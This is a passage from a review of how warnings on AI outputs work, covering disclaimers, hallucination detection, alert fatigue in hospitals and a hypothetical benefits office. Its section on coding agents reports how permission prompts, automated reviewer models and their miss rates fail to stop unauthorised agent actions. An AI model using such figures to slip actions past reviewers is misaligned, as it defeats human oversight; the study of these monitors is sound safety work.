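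### Reconciling the two studies

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kıyak and colleagues counted how often people changed their answer, whether the advice was good or bad. By that measure, the disclaimer shows almost no benefit on the logic questions. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, participants followed about 61% of it without the disclaimer and 57.5% with it. The disclaimer mainly changed which advice they followed, which the medical trial could not detect.

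The students also had less reliance to lose, because they switched only about 15% of the time, and an ambiguous case gave them little to check the advice against. Blanchard and colleagues describe the Bo experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is an odd reading, because the disclaimer did change behaviour on the logic questions.

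A third experiment, which the review does not include, suggests that people need to be prompted to judge accuracy. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people true and false answers from ChatGPT, half of them with a general warning modelled on ChatGPT's own. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy. The warning raised the share of subtly false answers they recognised from 25% to 32%, and of blatantly false ones from 48% to 57%. Their ratings of true answers hardly changed, so the warning had not just made them suspicious of everything. But it did not make them less willing to like or share false answers, although they disliked them slightly more often.

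So a general notice may help somewhat when a person is already judging the answer and has something to check it against. Nobody asked the caseworker in March to form a view before she read the recommendation, as Bo and colleagues asked their participants to do, and she never opened the payslips, so in practice she met neither condition. Both favourable experiments were also short, whereas she sees the same notice on every claim, and repetition may weaken any effect it has.

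### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some notices are part of the answer itself, as when a chatbot writes that it is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included explicit statements of this kind when answering 500 medical questions. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included them in 26.3% of answers. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

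For medical images, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems inconsistent with the paper's own details. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of its four image models from 2025, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%, which is still a substantial fall from 2023.

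Later studies report much higher rates of disclaimers, mostly because they also count advice to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues excluded such advice, reasoning that it does not disclose the model's limitations. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of four models to 227 patient questions in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and more urgent questions drew more explicit referrals. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts such advice, in a test of ten models on back pain in November 2025. It reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images, although the second figure covers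 just 50 answers.

The definition of a warning does not fully explain how often studies find one. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, used a definition close to the strict one, counting explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. The wording of the question probably affects the rate a great deal, so no single percentage describes how often chatbots warn patients.

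A referral may be more useful than a disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do next. An organisation that needs a notice should put it in its own software. If it leaves the wording to the model, the notice may disappear with the next update without anyone having decided to remove it.

In an interview for O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust and increase use. He adds that companies free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice by leaving people to judge the answers. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains its Claude models to acknowledge their limits and that its policy requires a qualified professional to review any medical use.

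### Who is responsible after a notice

Courts have given organisations little reason to think that disclosure protects them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia that Blanchard and colleagues describe, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The dispute concerned that other page rather than a warning beside the chatbot, so it applies to notices only by analogy. Still, if an organisation is responsible even when its own site has the correct answer, a notice that the chatbot may be wrong seems unlikely to excuse it.

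Professionals who use chatbots have also failed to catch their errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files after she submitted invented citations in a child custody dispute, and an Ontario judge ordered another lawyer to show why she should not be held in contempt. In the review's interpretation, the courts treated the false citations as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. A public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by May 2026. Without a count of all AI-assisted filings, that total is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that invented material keeps reaching courts long after the first sanctions made the risk well known.

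These cases suggest that a general notice at the benefits office would not transfer responsibility for a wrong refusal to the model or its supplier, but it could make the caseworker's position worse. A tribunal or a manager could point out that the screen displayed a warning that the recommendation might be wrong and that she did not check it. She could answer that her daily target left her no time to act on the warning.

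## Warnings about a particular output

A warning about a particular output requires some sign that it is more doubtful than other outputs. The sign may be that the model assigned a low probability to its words, that it gives different answers when asked the same question again, that the source documents are incomplete or contradictory, or that the case is unlike those the model was tested on. Each of these signs misses some errors. For example, checking probabilities or repeating the question won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time and with high probability.

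### Low token probability

Software can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a confidence score for the whole answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its score is the cube root of their product, about 0.76. The software shows a warning when the score falls below a threshold. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that scoring an answer this way requires no extra generation, so it adds almost no computation.

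Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this score less reliable. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 trivia questions to five small open models, each in a base version and a version with this further training. Among answers that scored 0.95 or more, 3% to 4% were wrong for the base versions, compared with 11% to 26% for the instruction-trained versions.

A threshold of 0.95 would still have flagged most of the trained models' wrong answers, because only 5% to 16% of them scored that high. But it would also have flagged 30% to 55% of the correct answers. At the benefits office, those rates would mean roughly 290 to 530 false warnings a week to catch at most 50 errors. The rates may not apply there, since these models are small by current standards and got more than half the questions wrong.

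A low score can also reflect uncertainty about wording, the same weakness as in the highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid the wording problem by comparing what answers mean. Semantic entropy takes three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The main experiments used ten answers.
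2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the simpler version of the formula is −Σ p ln p.

Suppose the office's system queries the model ten times about whether a claimant's regular income is above the limit. The answers "She earns too much to qualify" and "her income exceeds the limit" count as having the same meaning.

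| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Below the limit | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The documents do not settle it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total (semantic entropy) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The score would be 0 if all ten answers had meant the same and 2.30 if all ten had differed. A score of 0.90 would probably justify a warning.

Researchers usually score such methods by the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.69.

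The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered a question about a product launch sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. It also takes a lot of computation, since generating ten answers for each of the office's claims would mean 10,000 extra model runs a week.

Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into separate factual claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and test those. This method can still miss errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from four small models and found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. A warning system could therefore flag the first invented detail in a case summary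 but miss the details built on it.

### Errors the model makes every time

If the model counts the cleaner's back pay as regular income every time it reads her payslips, all ten answers will be "above the limit", the semantic entropy will be 0, and no warning will appear. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more broadly that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

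In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same wrong meaning as the original. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is mostly no better than chance and sometimes worse. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern holds, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve.

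Confidence scores miss many repeated errors, because models also assign those errors a high probability. When Huang and colleagues asked again about wrong answers that had scored 0.95 or more, the instruction-trained models gave the same false answer in 68% of cases.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by which method could detect them and adds a separate AI system that judges whether an answer is true.

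| The wrong answer | Token probability | Repeated answers | Separate AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies, with low probability | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |
| Varies, with high probability | Misses | Can detect | Can detect |
| Stays the same, with low probability | Can detect | Misses | Can detect |
| Stays the same, with high probability | Misses | Misses | Can detect if it does not share the mistake |

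The condition in the last cell matters because models trained on similar data can share a misconception. Still, when Tan and colleagues compared two models from different developers, they found that the second consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first made a self-consistent error. The office could have a model from another developer read the payslips without seeing the first model's recommendation, and warn the caseworker when the two disagree.

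Even a judge fails on questions that nobody could answer. Chauhan found that the best method of each type scored between 0.48 and 0.59 on such questions for all three models tested, because the models often confidently gave the same made-up answer each time. Chauhan recommends identifying these questions beforehand and refusing to answer them. In a benefits office, that means checking that the file contains the necessary documents before the model makes any recommendation.

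### Problem documents and unusual cases

Checks on the documents can catch errors that the model makes every time, because they do not depend on how probable the model's answer is. Software can flag an income figure with no supporting payslip, an application form that does not match the bank statement, or pay that doubles from one month to the next. The caseworker's warning in March came from a check for doubled pay.

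These checks miss errors that don't cause a discrepancy between documents. For example, the model may wrongly treat a large payment to the cleaner as regular. If it cites a payslip and a bank statement that both show the payment, every source exists and every figure matches. A source check also won't reveal that a document is missing if nobody knew it should be in the file.

The remaining sign is that a case is unusual. The office could test the model on old claims with known outcomes, measure its accuracy separately for groups such as people with irregular hours, and show a warning for groups where its accuracy is low. Where the test contained no similar claims, the warning should state that the model's accuracy on them is unknown. Rare cases may be a problem, since Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were concentrated on less popular subjects. Detectors that learn from examples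 have the same weakness. One that Farquhar and colleagues tested became less accurate when the questions differed from those in its training data.

This method gives no warning when the model gets an ordinary claim wrong. It also depends on someone thinking of the right groups to test. An office that tested by age and household size might never discover a problem with claims involving back pay.

### What sources and explanations do

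A correct warning is useful only if people act on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested several features that might help people notice errors in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people recruited online to answer eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

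| What came with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.)

Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them rely more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. An explanation of the cleaner's refusal would probably be that her monthly income exceeds the limit, which is coherent but repeats the mistake. A link to the payslip would give the caseworker evidence that the model did not write.

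Among people who saw a wrong answer without sources, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% if there was one. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, several of the 16 participants mistook ChatGPT's supporting details for a description of how it had reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that explanations can create unjustified confidence if they do not reflect a model's actual process.

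The benefit of sources was limited, however. People who had them still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. When people clicked a link, they were right on 37% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24% when they did not. Some of that difference may reflect more careful people choosing to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which AI systems do not guarantee.

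These results are also not a sufficient reason for an organisation to remove explanations. If Theta had been right 95% of the time, like the office's model, the rates in the table would give 77% correct decisions with both explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. People who know little about a subject benefit from following a mostly accurate system, even if they also follow more of its errors. A caseworker who has the payslips should be able to do better than that.

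Participants also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). One explanation contained the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, followed by figures that work out to about half. The result is tentative because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not add them deliberately. Software that finds and highlights such contradictions might still be worth testing.

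### Putting the evidence on the same screen

People open evidence far more often when it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 online participants an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict one click away on the same screen. Participants opened far more of the evidence than Kim's participants had. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

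The participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explaining the verdict, or why the system was uncertain, made no significant difference. But explanations reduced checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations.

All participants had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced overreliance. "Do more research" was also an easy choice because participants didn't have to do the research, as a caseworker with forty claims to clear would. It is still fairly clear that the relevant payslip should open beside the income figure, not in another system, which is an easy change to make.

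### Telling people where a model fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested warnings about the types of case an AI handles badly. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task, one group worked alone and another had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a warning on items of those types, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

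The warnings helped people tell apart two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused, but did not help them spot fake reviews. Each review had only two possible answers, so anyone who believed that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of review could have chosen the opposite of its answer and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI. People seem to need a warning that includes an action to take as well as an accuracy rate.

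In two of the three tasks, people who had the AI with these descriptions were more accurate overall than people working alone, but they were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI without the descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results when they credit the descriptions with improving reliance in all three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

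Another approach is to make the model's language match its confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

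The researchers then produced versions with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. In the cases where the wording matched the model's own score, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence that the wording improved people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. The wording is also only as reliable as the score, so if the model gave a wrong answer a high score, the wording would express high confidence in it.

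All of these experiments recruited participants online, and Warren and colleagues call for tests with experts in the relevant field. The trial with 72 AI-trained physicians is closer to professional work, but it combined its case-specific cue with a general note, so it can't isolate the cue's effect.

### Rewriting a vague warning

A typical warning based on a confidence score might read:

> Low confidence. Please review this recommendation carefully.

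The caseworker can't tell from this whether to doubt the claimant's identity, her address or her income. Reviewing everything would take too long, so she may review nothing. A better version would be:

> Regular monthly income may be too high. March pay is more than double February's, and the model counted all of it as regular. Check the March payslip for back pay. If there is any, recalculate income without it.

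This message states the doubtful fact and the reason for doubt, then gives a check that takes about a minute and says what to do with the result. It does not state that the payment is back pay, because the software detected only that the amount jumped. The payslip should appear next to the message.

A confidence score alone cannot produce this text, since it gives no reason for doubting the answer. The office needs someone who knows how claims go wrong to write a check on the income figure itself, and to do the same for each common error. That takes more work than setting a threshold. The wording is also untested. The caseworker in March ignored a warning that already mentioned the jump in income and the payslips, and a clearer message would not have given her more time.

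### When no warning appears

The main objection to output-specific warnings is that they make every other output look safe. Suppose the office's checks flag 100 of the week's 1,000 recommendations, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The other 900 contain 20 errors, an error rate of 2.2%, compared with 5% for all 1,000. Caseworkers would be right to trust these 900 somewhat more than before.

The warnings can do harm if caseworkers stop checking unflagged claims. If caseworkers caught 20 of the 50 errors before the warnings were introduced, and now catch none of the 20 in unflagged claims, they must catch more than 20 of the 30 flagged errors for the office to make fewer wrong decisions. If they catch only half of the flagged errors, wrong decisions rise from 30 to 35 a week. The unflagged errors are also likely to include those that the model repeats with high probability, and nothing on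 the screen would reveal them.

It is uncertain whether people do relax in this way. Cabrera and colleagues report that participants relied more on the AI for items without a warning when other items had one. However, for those items they report significant differences only from people who had no AI, not from people who had the AI without warnings. Extra reliance would also have been sensible in their experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on the unflagged items and 30% accurate on the flagged ones. Warnings in a real office will rarely separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones so clearly.

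The office can reduce the risk by avoiding green ticks and labels such as "verified", and by stating what the software checked. A note such as "Income compared with last month. Payments not checked for back pay" is less misleading than a blank space, although caseworkers may soon ignore it if it appears on every claim. A better safeguard is to measure the effect of the warnings. Before introducing them, the office can record how many known errors caseworkers find in a set of test claims, then repeat the test afterwards with similar errors that the software does not flag. If caseworkers find fewer the second time, the warnings have made them more likely to miss errors in unflagged claims.

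## How many warnings to show

An output-specific warning needs a threshold, such as the smallest jump in income that triggers a message. A low threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Suppose the benefits office can choose between two settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| Sound recommendations flagged (of 950) | 190 | 48 |
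| Total flags a week | 230 | 78 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 38% |

The sensitive setting flags 40 errors and the strict one flags 30, so the sensitive setting is better if caseworkers respond to both equally well. The strict setting is better if they act on its flags more than a third more often. For example, if they act on 50% of flagged errors under the sensitive setting and 80% under the strict one, they catch 20 and 24 errors respectively. If they act on only 60% under the strict setting, they catch 18, and the office should keep the sensitive setting. If they already act on more than 75% of flagged errors under the sensitive setting, they catch more than the 30 errors that the strict one flags.

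Only ten of the sensitive setting's 152 extra flags mark real errors. That is 6.6%, barely better than the 5% for claims picked at random. False alarms can also cause new mistakes. If caseworkers reject one in twenty of the sound recommendations that the software flags, the sensitive setting adds nine or ten wrong decisions a week and the strict one adds two or three.

How many warnings to show depends largely on whether people pay more attention when they see fewer. In alert fatigue, people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them.

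### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of using warnings. Their software alerts a doctor who orders a drug that may interact with another drug or trigger a recorded allergy. Unlike the office's warnings, these alerts concern the person's own order, so a doctor who overrides one is relying on their own judgement rather than a model's.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The drug interaction range is too wide for any one hospital to learn much from, and each study set its own criteria.

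Five of the studies looked for harm from the inappropriate overrides, and the review lists an increase in adverse drug effects for all five. For allergy alerts alone, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of outcomes, which showed that overriding the alerts did not often lead to harm.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more messages than they can sort into useful and useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular message the longer they have been seeing it. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations,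 and about 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

The results mostly supported overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them. Repeats, meaning alerts that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, also made a difference. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% drop in acceptance. (The drug alerts were less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.)

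Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. The second rate is about 70% higher, well above the one-third increase the office would need. But the comparison is rough because it counts useful and useless reminders alike, and the clinicians who received fewer may have received better ones.

The number of patients or visits per year had no detectable effect. An annual total does not measure how rushed anyone was when a reminder appeared, so this result does not show that a target of forty claims a day is harmless.

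### Why a high override rate can be right

Suppose the office's software counts a warning as overridden whenever the caseworker still follows the recommendation. Under the sensitive setting, a team that never made a mistake would override 190 of the 230 warnings, or 83%. A team that missed half of the flagged errors would override 210, or 91%. Both rates look alarming, but a manager who demanded a rate of 50% would push caseworkers to reject sound recommendations.

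A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden a warning that a drug combination could disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, 92% of those on the geriatric ward and 81% of those on the orthopaedic ward had an electrocardiogram, a reasonable precaution. Doctors changed the treatment of only three patients, after the test had shown a problem. It is unclear how many of the tests were a response to the alert, because the records gave this risk as the reason for only five and gave no reason for 66.

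A more useful approach is to compare override rates between alerts that matter and alerts that don't. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, so many of these overrides were probably sound. But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having received it, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The override rate barely changed with the danger, which suggests that prescribers were dismissing alerts out of habit. The researchers raise this possibility too, though they also estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

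*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that managers monitor response times, later safety and which staff receive the alerts, rather than relying on the override rate alone.

### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

The strongest trial dates from 2024, and no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug interactions. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched to it in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

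This trial is good evidence for selective alerts, but weaker evidence for cutting existing ones. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the system added warnings there instead of removing any. The trial also counted risky drug combinations, not injuries.

A Japanese university hospital tried only removing alerts. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed its doctors, and 55% admitted to sometimes dismissing alerts without examining them. The hospital then withdrew two alerts that had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One marked a drug as powerful, and the other warned that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment.

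The abstract reports no significant change in prescribing, but the results include a statistically significant rise of about half a percentage point in prescriptions with seven or more drugs. Doctors may therefore have been heeding the alert a little, even though it was unpopular. The researchers saw no harm to patients, but they did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the purpose of the cut.

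Some interruptions are worth having. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 study of sinusitis patients, compared a period when an alert ran silently with a later one when it interrupted the prescriber. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% to 30%, and prescribers took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. The comparison can't show whether a passive message would have worked as well.

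Rare alerts can also gain acceptance. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study of a machine-learning system, reports alerts on 2.28% of prescriptions and an acceptance rate of 56.55%. The study had no comparison group, and accepting an alert sometimes meant only adding a missing diagnosis to the record.

### Habituation to a familiar warning

Showing fewer warnings may not stop people from tuning out the ones that remain. Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated, and is essentially the desensitisation that Ancker and colleagues tested. Unlike overload, it can happen without many competing messages. A caseworker who sees one warning a day may still stop noticing it if it always looks the same.

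Much of the early evidence comes from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern across a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, according to a passage from the research in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

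The later field experiment is more useful because it measured behaviour rather than brain activity. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that people's adherence to warnings fell substantially over three weeks, but much less when the warnings changed their appearance each time. In the laboratory, four variations were enough to sustain attention. Varying the warnings' appearance would take the office little effort to try, as long as the income figure and the payslip stay in the same place.

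The hospital evidence on habituation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues saw no decline in response to six new reminders, but they measured acceptance monthly and could have missed a drop that was over within days. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.7 million alerts in a Seoul hospital that appeared beneath the prescription line without interrupting anyone. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, and the rate began to climb after about a year, which suggests that people can become habituated to passive warnings too.

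People do not always ignore warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's secure connection, but 70.2% of Chrome's. The researchers, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), could not tell whether Chrome's users were ignoring valid warnings or sensibly dismissing invalid ones.

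### Permission prompts for AI agents

Agents that write software raise the problem much more often, because many ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they were not agreeing to everything.

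As with overrides, a high approval rate may be right if nearly all the commands are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99% of the requests it examines. Fatigue does not explain that rate, because software does not get tired.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

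Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The 17% figure is more striking because it means most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before a long session could have worn them down. This suggests that fewer prompts alone would not have solved the problem.

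Both developers responded by asking people less often. Anthropic first let its agent work freely within fixed limits on files and network access, which reduced prompts by 84% in internal use, according to *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode, introduced in March 2026, in which a second model checks risky commands in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In OpenAI's illustration of its own version, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval, compared with three under automated review.

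The second model also has a threshold problem. In Anthropic's early tests, a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of real unauthorised actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, though these last two figures come from only 52 cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

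People also switch prompts off when they see too many. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything.

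The benefits office can have software settle routine discrepancies before the caseworker opens the claim, for example by recalculating income without a payment that the payslip labels as back pay. The office can't hand its decisions to a second model where the law requires a person to make them.

### Choosing which warnings interrupt

A warning can interrupt the caseworker, who must respond before continuing, or it can appear beside the relevant figure without requiring a response. The office can also withdraw the warning. The following procedure uses the office's own claims to choose among these options.

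1. Count how often each check produces a warning, and start with the most frequent. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.
2. Redo a sample of the flagged claims from the original documents to find out how often each warning is right. Include claims where the caseworker overrode the warning.
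3. Repair the trigger before giving up on the warning. One Mayo alert about suicidal thoughts responded to old entries in a patient's list of problems, not to the reason for admission. In Geneva, the software counted drugs that patients could take if needed, whether or not they had recently taken them, and this nearly doubled the number of high-risk alerts. The office should at least stop repeating a warning about a payment that a caseworker has already checked.
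4. Let a warning interrupt only if the error would do serious harm, the caseworker can check it on the spot, and the warning is right reasonably often. Make it passive if it is less reliable but would help someone who is already looking at that figure. Withdraw it if it is hardly better than picking claims at random, or if the caseworker can do nothing about it.
5. Test caseworkers on planted errors before and after the change. About 40 flagged errors under each arrangement should be enough to tell a 50% response from an 80% one, but not to settle a close contest.
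6. Give each warning an owner and a review date. Keep withdrawn checks running in the background, so that the office can see what they would have flagged.

Suppose the sensitive setting's 230 flags come from four checks, and that each flag takes two minutes to investigate.

| Check | Flags a week | Errors among them | Checking time per error found | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income has more than doubled | 40 | 18 | 4 minutes | Interrupt |
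| Declared income does not match the bank statement | 38 | 12 | 6 minutes | Interrupt |
| Household size differs from the last claim | 60 | 5 | 24 minutes | Passive |
| Low confidence score, with no reason given | 92 | 5 | 37 minutes | Withdraw |

The strict setting combines the first two checks. At forty claims a day, the office needs five caseworkers, so each would be interrupted about three times a day instead of nine.

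The office would do better to replace the last check with a random sample of claims that takes the same time to review. The last check takes 37 minutes to prevent a wrong refusal and a seven-month appeal, which is not long enough to justify withdrawing it on time alone. But random checks would find an error every 40 minutes without teaching caseworkers that warnings are usually false.

A warning that is rarely right may still be worth interrupting caseworkers for if the harm is grave enough. If one flag in fifty shows that the office is about to stop the income of someone who has no other way to buy food, spending 100 minutes on checking is reasonable. There can be only a few such exceptions, because each one adds to the false alarms that caseworkers see.

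Regulators require some warnings, as they did with several of the most overridden ones at Mayo. The office can't withdraw required warnings, but it may be able to make them passive or send them to someone other than the caseworker.

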